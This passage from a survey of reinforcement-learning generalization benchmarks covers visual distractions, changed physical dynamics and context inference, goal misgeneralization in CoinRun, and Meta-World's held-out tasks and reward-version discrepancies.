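Newer protocols often combine all of these shifts. *VIGOR* (2026) tests agents trained for the Control Suite on seven categories of distraction at two levels each, and includes camera position among the "appearance factors" along with colour, lighting and background. An average over the fourteen settings therefore mixes shifts that an agent can handle by ignoring part of the image with changes in camera position, which it can't handle that way.

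### When training images resemble the test

If an agent trains in a single clean environment, the obvious remedy is data augmentation, which had already helped in CoinRun. Hansen and Wang compare two strong ways of altering the training images. Random convolution passes the image through a filter with random weights, which changes colours and textures but leaves shapes recognizable. Random overlay, which they introduced, blends the image o with an unrelated photograph ε:

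o′ = 0.5 o + 0.5 ε.

The photographs come from Places, a dataset of 1.8 million scenes. The result looks like a half-transparent robot in front of a street or a kitchen.

SODA uses strongly altered images only to train its encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into a short list of numbers. In a separate training task, the encoder learns to give an altered image the same encoding as the original. The policy learns only from images without the strong alterations. The alternative is to train SAC's policy directly on the altered images. With cropping alone, SAC's average return on video_easy over the five tasks is 521.

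| Method | Random convolution | Random overlay |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 277 | 743 |
| SODA | 583 | 810 |

With overlay, SODA scores 67 points higher than SAC. Switching SODA from convolution to overlay raises its score by 227 points. On this test set, the choice of image augmentation therefore matters considerably more than the choice between these two methods when both use overlay. The test puts natural scenes behind the robot, and overlay training puts natural scenes on top of it. Much of the gain may come from training on the kind of image used in the test, even if no training photograph reappears in the test clips.

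Coverage can't be the whole explanation, because SODA with overlay also averaged 826 on color_hard, compared with 568 for cropping alone, even though recoloured robots look very little like robots blended with photographs. Training directly on the test distribution doesn't guarantee good performance either. Hansen and Wang trained SAC on the random colours and report that it either failed to solve the tasks or settled on a mediocre policy. They repeated the comparison on a task in which a robot arm pushes a cube to a target, for which they also report the training returns.

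| Method | Training | Random colours | Video backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 14.5 | 7.2 | 0.9 |
| SAC trained on random colours | 9.3 | 7.8 | 7.0 |
| SAC with overlay | 15.8 | 13.5 | 7.6 |
| SODA with overlay | 21.3 | 18.0 | 13.9 |

The agent trained on random colours has the smallest generalization gap on them, 1.5 points, but its test return is less than half of SODA's because too much variety made the task hard to learn. SODA avoids some of that difficulty by not training its policy on strongly altered images, so part of its advantage comes from learning the task better.

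A cleaner test of coverage would use backgrounds unlike any photograph, such as moving geometric patterns. If overlay training still helped as much, the encoder would have learned to ignore backgrounds in general, not just natural scenes.

Other work agrees that augmentation accounts for much of the performance on these benchmarks. *Measuring Visual Generalization in Continuous Control from Pixels* (2020), which built a similar benchmark on the Control Suite, found that recent representation learning methods were not enough and that augmentation looked more promising. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that agents need strong augmentations, such as overlay and random convolution, to get enough visual diversity for the DMControl Generalization Benchmark. Stone and colleagues would object to taking augmentation too far, because they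 treat distractions as part of the problem and hold that the agent cannot simply sample more of them. A researcher who augments with natural photographs and tests on natural videos comes close to sampling more distractions.

*Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026) presents a method that separates the robot from the background. It averages 797 on video_hard and 806 on color_hard over five tasks. SODA scored 381, 771 and 429 on the video_hard versions of walker walk, walker stand and cartpole swingup. The two methods' scores are not directly comparable because the newer method learns from pairs of images that come partly from the benchmark itself, while agents in the original protocol see only the clean environment during training. The new scores measure generalization to unseen backgrounds only if the training pairs exclude the test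 clips, and even then the method has had a kind of data that SODA did not use.

### A simple baseline against elaborate methods

Besides augmenting the images, researchers have also changed what the encoder learns from them, usually by adding a training objective. In *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control*, Tomar, Mishra and colleagues (2021) examined which of these objectives matter. They used six Control Suite tasks with driving videos in the background during both training and evaluation, so their study mostly concerns learning under distraction.

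Their baseline adds two predictions to SAC. It predicts the encoding of the next image from the action and the encoding of the current image, then predicts the reward from the predicted encoding. Without the reward prediction, performance collapsed. An encoder can make its next output perfectly predictable by giving every image the same encoding, and predicting rewards rules this out. The baseline scored nearly as well with background videos as without them.

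It also matched or beat most of the more elaborate methods. Dreamer, which learns to reconstruct the whole image, did well on clean backgrounds but failed on some tasks with videos, which makes sense because most of the pixels it has to reconstruct belong to the video. Contrastive objectives, which train the encoder to tell matching pairs of images from mismatched ones, did no better than the simple predictions.

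Random cropping improved the results. Tomar and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, which always places the robot in the middle of the image, so a crop removes only background. To test this, they moved the robot off-centre or zoomed out, then compared normalized scores on two tasks for cropping and for mirroring the image, which removes nothing.

| Augmentation | Standard view | Off-centre | Zoomed out |
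|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Mirror | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

They call the drop for cropping drastic, but the table supports a weaker claim, that cropping loses its advantage when the robot is small. The reported spread for most of these numbers is between 0.07 and 0.14, as large as the differences. Their explanation is also incomplete. An 84 × 84 pixel crop of a 100 × 100 image keeps 71% of the area, including all the background next to the robot. In the experiments of Stone and colleagues, cropping raised SAC's score from 265 to 836 on clean images, where there was no distraction to remove.

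The ranking changed again on Atari with a budget of 100,000 steps, where the simple baseline fell well behind SPR, a method that also predicts future encodings and adds augmentation. When Tomar and colleagues applied SPR's objective to the Control Suite with video backgrounds, it gave little or no improvement. They conclude that a claim that a method is best on a whole benchmark is less informative than a claim about tasks with particular properties, such as frequent rewards or irrelevant motion in the image.

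### Behavioural metrics in 370 configurations

One family of methods aims at irrelevant detail directly. A behavioural metric measures how different two situations are by what follows from them, whatever they look like. DBC, a well-known example, trains the encoder so that for two images with encodings s₁ and s₂

distance(s₁, s₂) ≈ |r₁ − r₂| + γ · W(next₁, next₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards, W is the distance between the predicted next encodings and γ is a discount slightly below 1. If the same pose appears before two backgrounds, the rewards agree and so should everything that follows, so the two images ought to get the same encoding.

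Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, tested whether this works in practice. They compared five such methods with plain SAC and with DeepMDP, which predicts the reward and the next encoding, much like Tomar's baseline. They used 20 tasks with joint readings and 14 with images, in 370 combinations of task and noise. In the image tasks, the background was clean, a fixed photograph, a video or random noise, and the photographs and videos came in both grey and colour. The researchers tested each agent on the backgrounds it had trained with and, separately, on new ones of the same kind.

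SAC and DeepMDP were strong competitors. RAP, a metric method, did best overall on images, although other methods did better on particular tasks, and DBC came last. Theory suggests one reason for the mixed results. An exact metric that accounts for every possible action filters out irrelevant noise, but the practical methods approximate a version tied to the agent's current policy, or a related distance, and these do not guarantee such filtering in general.

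Results depended on whether the backgrounds were grey or coloured and whether they changed during training. Many earlier papers used grey videos, and some of them showed colour backgrounds in their illustrations but used grey ones in their experiments. Luo and colleagues found that grey videos were hardly more difficult than a clean background for SAC and DeepMDP. Plain SAC lost little performance even on new grey videos, so a good score on them is weak evidence that a special objective helps. New colour videos were considerably harder, probably because a coloured robot stands out more against grey, though the study doesn't test this. When agents trained with one fixed photograph as the background, every method struggled with a new photograph. This setting is close to clean training because the background doesn't change until the test.

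Normalization mattered even more. Most methods' image encoders included layer normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs, but the default encoders for joint readings did not. Luo and colleagues added it on six tasks in which the agent received joint readings together with random numbers. DeepMDP's average return rose from 364 to 790, moving it from sixth of the seven methods to first. SimSR, the metric method that had led with 776, barely changed, at 772. SimSR already rescales its encodings by design, so the original comparison had given it an advantage unrelated to its metric.

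## Changed physical parameters: gravity, mass, friction and actuators

Lower friction or a weaker motor changes the effect of a robot's actions, so its best movements may change too, whereas a new visual background leaves them unchanged. In a contextual MDP, such physical changes are called dynamics variation, and an agent that behaves the same way in every context may do badly in all of them.

### Default, random and extreme ranges

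*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) introduced an early benchmark for such changes, built from six familiar control tasks. CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), MountainCar, Acrobot and Pendulum each have two or three adjustable parameters, such as mass and length. HalfCheetah and Hopper, which are simulated walking robots, have three each. The agent observes the system's state, such as joint positions, but not the parameters.

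Each task has three versions. The default version keeps every parameter at its usual value. The random version draws each parameter from an interval around that value at the start of every episode. The extreme version draws from two intervals, one on each side of the random version's interval. These are the ranges for HalfCheetah.

| Parameter | Default | Random | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor power | 0.90 | 0.70–1.10 | 0.50–0.70 or 1.10–1.30 |
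| Torso density | 1,000 | 750–1,250 | 500–750 or 1,250–1,500 |
| Friction | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 | 0.2–0.5 or 1.1–1.4 |

In the extreme version, all three parameters lie outside their random intervals at once, so it is impossible to tell from a low score which of them caused it. Packer and colleagues also chose the ranges by hand so that an agent trained on the default version would struggle in the random one and fail in the extreme one, so the size of the drop in performance depends partly on that choice.

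They measure success as the percentage of episodes in which the agent reaches a goal, such as walking 20 metres. A heavier torso changes the robot's energy use, and with it the reward, even if the robot walks just as far. Three scores summarize the results:

- Default: the agent trains and tests on the default version.
- Interpolation: it trains and tests on the random version.
- Extrapolation: the geometric mean of three success rates, for training on default and testing on random, training on default and testing on extreme, and training on random and testing on extreme.

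The study compared two plain algorithms, A2C and PPO, with two methods built for generalization, EPOpt and RL². EPOpt trains normally for 100 iterations, then updates the policy only on the worst tenth of its episodes to make the policy robust in difficult contexts. RL² feeds a recurrent network its previous action and reward so that it can infer the dynamics as it acts. RL² agents played two episodes in each test environment and were scored only on the second, so they had a practice episode, which zero-shot evaluation does not allow. The scores are averages over the six tasks.

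| Algorithm | Network | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | feed-forward | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| PPO | feed-forward | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| EPOpt-PPO | feed-forward | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |
| EPOpt-A2C | feed-forward | 2.5 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| A2C | recurrent | 81.3 | 72.2 | 60.8 |
| PPO | recurrent | 26.5 | 41.0 | 21.6 |
| RL²-A2C | recurrent | 45.8 | 46.3 | 33.5 |
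| RL²-PPO | recurrent | 22.2 | 29.9 | 21.4 |

The table supports a narrower claim than Packer and colleagues' conclusion that the plain algorithms generalize better than the specialized ones. EPOpt-PPO has the best interpolation score, and it beat PPO on the three tasks with continuous actions. EPOpt-A2C solved almost nothing even in the default environment, so its low scores elsewhere show a failure to learn rather than to generalize. Much the same applies to RL²-PPO, since plain PPO also performed very poorly with the same recurrent network.

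The extrapolation score also puts the specialized methods at a disadvantage. Two of its three parts come from agents trained only on the default version, which has a single setting of the parameters, so EPOpt has no difficult contexts to concentrate on and RL² has no differences to detect. Only the third part, training on the random version and testing on the extreme one, measures whether these methods generalize beyond a range of contexts they trained on.

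Scores differ greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. On CartPole, A2C with the feed-forward network scored 100 for interpolation and 94 for extrapolation. On Hopper, PPO scored 86 in the default environment, 40 for interpolation and 10 for extrapolation.

### CARL: hiding or showing the context

*Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) introduced CARL, a library that turns the parameters of existing tasks into contexts. It covers classic control problems, walking robots, Super Mario levels and a task of designing RNA sequences. Of its 145 adjustable features, 99% affect the dynamics and 4% affect the reward. Researchers can choose the training and test ranges and decide whether the agent sees the context values.

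In one experiment, Benjamins and colleagues trained a SAC agent on the standard Pendulum task, then tested it while changing one feature at a time, from 0.1 to 2.2 times its default value. Changing the range of starting angles had little effect, but the agent did badly at some values of gravity, pendulum length, maximum speed and the simulator's time step. They conclude that zero-shot generalization can't compensate for such changes. However, they acknowledge that some settings may be impossible for any agent, so the experiment alone can't establish this conclusion.

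The optimality gap helps separate hard contexts from poor agents. It is the best possible return in each context minus the agent's return, averaged over contexts. The best possible return is usually unknown, but it can be estimated by training a specialist agent on each context. In a CartPole experiment with 64 pole lengths between 0.25 and 0.75, a single agent trained on all the lengths without observing them scored at least 30 points less than the specialists on average and completed about 40% fewer episodes. Every length was in the training set, so unseen contexts did not cause this loss.

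Showing the agent the context is the obvious remedy, and the simplest way is to append the values to its observation. The results were mixed:

- In a walking task where the viscosity varied between 1 and 2.5 times the default, agents that saw the context learned faster and failed less often in testing. The best of them saw only the feature that varied, not the full list.
- On Pendulum, with lengths between 1 and 2.2 times the default, seeing the length made no meaningful difference to the average return. The agent without it was far better on some lengths and worse on others.
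- On CartPole with both gravity and pole length varying, the agent that saw neither did much better.

Benjamins and colleagues suspect that the effects of gravity and length cancel out in the last case. This is plausible because how fast a pole topples depends on gravity divided by length. A pole twice as long under twice the gravity topples at the same rate, so an agent may need little information about either.

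They also trained CartPole agents on the three shapes of training set that Kirk and colleagues propose, which range from a full rectangle of values for two factors to two crossing lines. Neither kind of agent reliably handled new combinations of familiar values, let alone values outside the trained ranges.

### Why ignoring the context can be the wrong aim

Benjamins and colleagues prove that if a state is reachable in two contexts but requires different actions in each, no policy that takes only the state as input can be optimal in both. A hidden change in the dynamics can create such a state.

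Suppose an agent should move an object exactly one unit to the right at each step. Its action a moves the object by a × c, where c is a hidden property of the motor, equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability and constant for the episode. The reward at each step is

r = −(a·c − 1)².

If the agent takes the same action in both contexts, its expected reward is

−½(a − 1)² − ½(−a − 1)² = −(a² + 1).

This is highest at a = 0, where it equals −1. An agent that knows c can choose a = c and earn 0. The best action for c = +1 earns −4 when c = −1, so it averages −2.

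The best fixed policy is therefore to do nothing. It earns the same reward in both contexts, so it has no generalization gap, but it never moves the object. Training an agent to ignore c would lead to this policy, whereas if c changed only the background, the same training would just remove a distraction.

An agent with memory can infer c by pushing gently with a = 0.1 and watching which way the object moves. The first step gives an average reward of −1.01, and from then on the agent can choose a = c and receive 0. Its average total over ten steps is therefore −1.01, compared with −10 for the agent that does nothing. The agent has to remember its action as well as the movement, because it can't learn anything about the motor from seeing the object move left unless it knows which way it pushed. It also has to choose a nonzero action, since a = 0 leaves the object in place in both contexts.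 If the position readings are noisy, a gentle push may not be enough to identify c, and a full push of a = 1 gives an average reward of −2.

As in the corridor with the hidden goal, memory comes close to restoring the principle of unchanged optimality.

### Inferring the context from recent steps

In RL², a recurrent network learns what to remember by training on reward alone. Other methods train a separate encoder that turns recent experience into a short list of numbers describing the context. In *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the encoder takes a sample of transitions (state, action, next state), and the policy receives its output along with the current state. During training, the algorithm looks up stored transitions by context, so they can come from earlier episodes. A strict zero-shot test would have to limit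 the encoder to transitions from the current episode.

*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* introduced the Actuator Inversion Benchmark, which is built around the case of c = ±1. In eight of its tasks, a binary context either reverses the effect of the actions or swaps two control channels. These tasks also have a second, continuous context variable, such as the mass of an object, the length of a pole or the length of a robot's legs. Other tasks vary only continuous parameters, such as gravity and actuator strength. In this benchmark, contexts are overlapping if a single policy without memory or access to the context can do well in all of them, and non-overlapping otherwise.

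Each experiment samples 20 contexts for training, 20 more from the same range and 20 from outside it, with no context in more than one set. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1, with ten runs per method. A hypernetwork is a network that outputs some of another network's weights.

| Method | How the policy gets the context | Overlapping | Non-overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | it doesn't | 0.71 | 0.41 |
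| Concat | true values, appended to the state | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Decision Adapter | true values, through a hypernetwork | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Amago | recurrent memory | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| DMA | inferred values, appended to the state | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| DMA*-SH | inferred values, through a hypernetwork | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Domain randomization trains an agent on many contexts without showing it which one it is in. It does as well as Concat when contexts overlap, which agrees with the CARL results in which seeing the context didn't help. When contexts conflict, it does much worse than every method that can see or infer them.

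DMA*-SH, the paper's own method, does better than Concat even though Concat receives the true context, probably because the context enters the network differently. When a motor is reversed, the right action is the normal action multiplied by −1. A hypernetwork can produce this multiplication directly by changing the weights, whereas a network with the context c appended to its input has to build it from sums. DMA*-SH trains its encoder and hypernetwork only to predict how the state will change, then reuses the generated weights in the policy.

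The method achieved higher returns than DMA, although its inferred context carried less information about the true context. In a task with variable mass and a reversible motor, its encodings separated the two motor directions but overlapped for different masses. The method had learned to ignore mass, which hardly affects the best action.

The scores in the table pool all three sets, so a third of the contexts are training contexts. On the held-out contexts alone, the paper reports an average advantage for DMA*-SH of 58.1% over domain randomization and 11.5% over Concat. Where the actions can reverse, even the out-of-range set extrapolates only in mass or length, because the reversal switch has just two values and 20 sampled training contexts will almost certainly include both.

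### A world model that sees gravity and pole length

In *Dreaming of Many Worlds*, Prasanna, Farid and colleagues (2024) studied Dreamer, which learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on imagined episodes from that model. They used two CARL tasks, with test values inside and outside the training ranges.

| Task | Parameter | Training range | Test values |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | gravity | 4.9–14.7 | 0.98–19.6 |
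| CartPole | pole length | 0.35–0.75 | 0.1–1.0 |
| Walker | gravity | 4.9–14.7 | 0.98–19.6 |
| Walker | actuator strength | 0.5–1.5 | 0.1–2.0 |

They compared four agents. One trained only in the default context. The other three trained on 100 contexts from the training range: one didn't see the context's parameter values, one had them appended to its observation, and one used a redesigned model (cRSSM) that receives them at each step of its predictions. Each agent worked either from images or from numerical readings of the state. A score of 0 matches the performance of random play, and a score of 1 matches that of a specialist trained in a similar context. These are the results with both parameters varying.

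| Agent | CartPole, images: in range | One outside | Both outside | Walker, readings: in range | One outside | Both outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default only | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Context hidden | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Context appended | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| cRSSM | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

The columns with both parameters outside the training range show full extrapolation. Varied training helped everywhere, and on CartPole with images, each better way of supplying the context helped further. cRSSM had the best average over all tasks and settings. On Walker with numerical readings, however, the agent that never saw the context extrapolated best after 500,000 training steps, although cRSSM had been ahead after 100,000, at 0.45 to 0.40.

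Tests outside the training range are not always hard. When only gravity changed, a CartPole agent trained only at normal gravity (9.8) scored 1.00 from numerical readings and 0.94 from images on values from a tenth of normal to twice normal. From numerical readings, every agent also scored at least 0.99 on pole lengths outside the training range. From images, the default agent scored only 0.06 on the same lengths, and cRSSM scored 0.37. The physics was identical in both cases, so most of the difficulty with unfamiliar poles must come from perceiving them in images rather than from balancing them.

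The models' reconstructed images are consistent with this interpretation. Given a pole of length 1.0, the model with the context appended reconstructed the longest pole from its training data, while cRSSM added some pixels on top.

### Training in a single context

All these methods need many training contexts, which may be expensive if each one is a physical robot. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar, 2025) uses knowledge of the physics in place of the missing contexts. The agent trains in one context, c₀, which it sees as part of its input. At each step it also receives the derivatives of the dynamics and the reward with respect to the context, which describe how the next state and reward would change if the context changed slightly.

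With deterministic dynamics, each recorded step can then stand in for a step in a nearby context c. The method, context sample enhancement (CSE), replaces the next state s′ with

s′ + (∂s′/∂c)(c − c₀),

corrects the reward in the same way, and relabels the step with c. For a smooth enough environment, Chapman and colleagues prove that the resulting error in the estimated value of an action grows at most with the square of the distance from c₀. In a small grid world where the context was the probability of slipping, the measured error grew at about that rate.

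For a pendulum, the approximation becomes inaccurate when the length changes substantially. Gravity accelerates the pendulum in proportion to g/l, so the correction for a single step is exact for a change in gravity but not for a change in length. Starting from l = 1 with g = 1, the linear estimate of g/l at l = 1.1 is 0.9, and the true value is 0.909. At l = 1.5 the estimate is 0.5 and the true value is 0.667. At l = 2 the estimate is zero, which would mean gravity has no effect on the pendulum.

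The experiments compared CSE with plain SAC, which trains only at c₀, and with an agent trained on real data from contexts around c₀. Chapman and colleagues treat this second baseline as an ideal to approach.

- On a pendulum with variable gravity, mass, length and target torque (between −1 and 1), CSE and the agent with real data consistently beat plain SAC as gravity and the torque varied. CSE was clearly the better of the two in some contexts, such as torques above 0.6.
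- On HalfCheetah with a target speed as the context, both held up almost perfectly between 0 and 2. Above 2.6, plain SAC did best.
- On Ant, a four-legged robot with a target direction, CSE mostly matched the agent with real data but fell behind it over part of the range.

The last two tasks change the reward but not the physics. Plain SAC is also a weak baseline in all three tasks, because its context input never varied in training and the network could not learn what it means. Every test context except c₀ is therefore extrapolation for plain SAC, whereas CSE trains on estimates for contexts near c₀, and only those beyond the chosen radius are entirely new to it. CSE requires derivatives that few real systems provide, so it replaces the burden of collecting data with that of knowing the equations.

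### A moved room and the choice of coordinates

*Before We Adapt* also uses the term "physical context", but for a room's location and layout rather than gravity or mass. The agent can turn left, turn right or step forward in a grid, and these rules never change. The study trained two algorithms that learn world models, Dyna-Q and TD-MPC, for 100,000 steps in one room of 13 × 13 squares, then measured how well their models predicted the next step in other rooms without further training. It reports prediction error relative to the training room on a logarithmic scale, where 1 means ten times the error, but not returns.

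The models received the agent's direction, plus its global coordinates, its distances to the nearest obstacles, or both. Two of the new rooms lay outside the training range along one coordinate, and a third lay outside it along both, which the paper calls full extrapolation. Errors grew for models given global coordinates, especially further from the training room, but stayed much steadier for models given distances. Models given both had results in between.

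These rooms also differed in layout, so further tests moved the training room by 26 or 39 squares without changing its walls or obstacles. The pattern was the same. A model given coordinates must extrapolate after such a move because every position is new to it, whereas a model given distances receives exactly the inputs it had in training. The paper therefore treats the distance results as an optimistic reference.

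Ignoring the context is the right aim here, unlike with a reversed motor, because stepping forward works the same way in every room. TD-MPC learned an internal representation that could have ignored the context, but did not reliably do so. A simple classifier that read the agent's direction from that representation in the training room did not always work in the other rooms.

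## CoinRun with the coin moved: why benchmarks rarely vary the goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) moved the coin away from the far right of the CoinRun level to test whether agents had learned to go to the coin or only to run right.

Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents on 100,000 Procgen levels for 200 million steps, with the coin in its usual place. In the test levels, the coin lay at a random spot within reach. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in the new environment but uses them to pursue something other than the reward. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent dies or gets stuck.

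The standard CoinRun test could not have shown this, because the coin is at the far right in its test levels too, so both policies have the same training return, test return and generalization gap. Adding training levels doesn't help. These agents trained on 500 times as many levels as Procgen's easy mode provides, and the coin was at the end of every one.

### Running right or running to the wall

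The coin in a training level lies next to a wall, so the agents might have learned to go to the wall rather than right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached this wall, it went through to the other side.

PPO also trains a critic, a part of the network that estimates how much reward will follow from the current state. The critic's estimates were highest just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually is, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

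In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Help consistently improved the agents' scores. But when the decision to ask depended on the agents' internal state, they asked only after making a mistake. Further tests suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin, and so was unlikely to signal that the coin had moved.

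In the original experiment, the coin still seems to have had some influence on the agents, though not much. An agent that ignores the coin will bump into it now and then, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Their agents missed the visible coin less often than that, even when they had never seen a moved coin in training.

### How many moved coins it takes

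Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents, placing the coin at random in different shares of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of the levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. Because these agents had seen moved coins in training, this part of the study does not test them on an unseen kind of level.

Two percent of 100,000 levels is 2,000 levels, more than Procgen agents need before they begin to generalize. In easy mode, which has 200 training levels, 2% would be four levels, and the experiment doesn't show whether four would be enough.

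The coins do not have to cover the whole level during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicated the experiment, reports that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level extrapolated to collecting coins anywhere in it. A maze game required wider variation. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and the agents still went to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Spreading the cheese over a larger region around the corner improved the results, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

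Another approach is to minimize the agent's worst expected regret instead of maximizing its average return, as ordinary training does. Regret is the best possible return in a level minus the agent's return. Suppose the coin is worth 10 points and is moved in 1% of levels, and an agent always runs to the end and misses the moved coins. The agent still averages 9.9 points, so an algorithm that comes within 1% of the best average may produce this behaviour. But the agent's regret is 10 points in each level with a moved coin, so an algorithm that minimizes the worst expected regret has to account for those levels.

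*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves a general version of this argument and tests it in generated grid worlds. Training on randomly drawn levels produced goal misgeneralization. Regret-based methods were more robust, though they did not always find the policy the theory requires. But these methods can only prioritize levels that the generator can produce. If the coin is at the end of every possible training level, a policy of running right has zero regret on all of them.

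*CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports success with an agent that kept learning in moved-coin levels without receiving reward there. The agent had data from the test levels, so its result is not zero-shot.

### The reward rule stayed the same

The agent earns 10 points for touching the coin and nothing for anything else in both training and testing, so moving the coin does not change the goal. In contextual MDP terms, the context changes the starting state, and the coin's position no longer correlates with the end of the level. The reward function would change if the agent instead earned 10 points for touching the wall and nothing for touching the coin.

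The moved-coin test therefore satisfies the principle of unchanged optimality, since going to the coin is the best policy in every level and the coin is in plain view. But the principle guarantees only that a suitable policy exists, not that the training levels distinguish it from others, and here "go right" fits them equally well. Langosco and colleagues accept that failure is then unavoidable unless the algorithm happens to favour the explanation the designer intended.

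They also distinguish their result from reward misspecification, in which the designer rewards the wrong thing and the agent scores highly by doing it. In CoinRun, the reward function was correct throughout, and the agents scored badly on it.

A correlation can break at test time even if it was imperfect in training. In another of their games, agents collect keys and earn a reward for each chest they open with one. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so gathering every key was a good strategy. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, and the agents went out of their way to collect keys they could not use.

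Sometimes training doesn't determine which behavior counts as correct generalization. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to reach yellow things or lines, and the training was consistent with both.

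Brown and Young (2026) tested this kind of choice on a large scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents learned to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, and most then trained on another object. Brown and Young then put the agents in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs from a set of 24, and recorded which object each agent reached first over 100 episodes per pair. The choices were fairly consistent. Giving each object a single score for each agent, like a chess rating, predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs held out from fitting.

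Shape tended to matter more than colour, the opposite of the yellow gem result, so neither study alone is enough to predict an agent's choice. Agents also kept preferences from the first stage of training through the second, even for features that the new goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, swapping the order of training could significantly change what the agent pursued. A test score on the final task would not measure any of these effects.

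### When the agent needs to be told the goal

Changing the reward itself raises a different problem. Suppose a robot arm faces a half-open drawer and is rewarded in some episodes for opening it and in others for closing it, but the scene looks the same in both. As in the corridor with the hidden goal, a robot that must commit to one action cannot succeed more than half the time if both kinds of episode are equally common. If 80% of the episodes reward opening, a robot that always opens the drawer scores 80%, which may look respectable even though it fails every closing task.

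A designer who varies the reward must therefore give the agent some sign of the current goal, and each way of doing so changes what the benchmark measures.

- A picture of the desired outcome works well for places and arrangements of objects. The agent has to match the picture to what its camera shows, so the test also involves vision. A single picture cannot show a speed, or a rule such as "don't spill".
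- A vector can hold the coordinates of a target, and new coordinates can then lie inside or outside the trained range, like new values of friction. A vector can also be a mere task label, with a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere. Such a label is useless for a new task, because the agent has never learned what that position means.
- A sentence can describe a much wider range of tasks, including new combinations of familiar words. If the agent fails, it may have misunderstood the sentence or been unable to do what it asked.
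- Feedback lets the agent discover the goal from the rewards it receives. The score then depends on how well the agent explores and how many attempts it gets. The test remains zero-shot only if all of this happens within one episode.

Kirk and colleagues give this extra design work as a reason why reward variation is uncommon. Of the 55 environments in their survey, 20 vary the reward, and none varies the reward alone. A generator can produce a thousand layouts that share one rule for success, but each new goal needs its own rule and a way to communicate it to the agent. One environment in the survey, MDP Playground, can change its reward function but has no way to describe the change to the agent.

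### Meta-World and its held-out tasks

*Meta-World* (2019) was designed to test agents on new tasks. It criticizes earlier benchmarks for treating different running speeds of the same simulated robot as different tasks, because training on such a narrow range can't prepare an agent for a really new task. Meta-World has 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer, pushing a coffee mug or assembling parts. In its ML10 and ML45 versions, the agent trains on 10 or 45 tasks and is then tested on five others.

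*Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) revised the benchmark and documented how it works. Each observation contains 39 numbers: 18 for the current positions of the gripper and objects, 18 for the previous step, and three for the coordinates of the goal. An agent tested on the tasks it trained on sees the goal coordinates and a task label. In ML10 and ML45, the environment replaces the goal coordinates with zeros, and the agent has to work out from experience what earns a reward. It gets 10 episodes to adapt to each test task before scoring begins, so the standard protocol is not zero-shot.

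Removing those 10 episodes would not by itself produce a fair zero-shot test, because the agent would have little information about the task beyond the arrangement of the objects. Restoring the coordinates would show it where something should end up, but not necessarily what to move or how. A task label would not help either, for the reason given above. A zero-shot version would need a richer description of each task, and the result would depend partly on that description.

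McLean and colleagues tested RL², the recurrent method that infers its situation from past actions and rewards, and MAML, which learns starting weights that a few updates can adapt to a new task. They describe overall performance on the held-out tasks as modest, even though the agents were allowed to practice. For MAML, the size of the task set made almost no difference. They attribute much of the difficulty to the small number of task types and suggest a broader range, with more ways of combining skills. That is plausible, but the MAML results don't suggest that adding more tasks of the present kind would be enough.

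The revision also found that new reward functions (V2) had replaced the original ones (V1) without proper documentation. In the task of picking up an object and placing it at a target, the V1 reward per step rises to about 1,200, while V2 never exceeds 10. Researchers had copied scores from earlier papers without noticing that the rewards were different. The table shows success rates, in percent, for three methods tested on the same 10 tasks they trained on. The published figures all come from one paper's comparison.

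| Method | Published | Rerun with V1 | Rerun with V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SM | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| PaCo | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| MOORE | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 |

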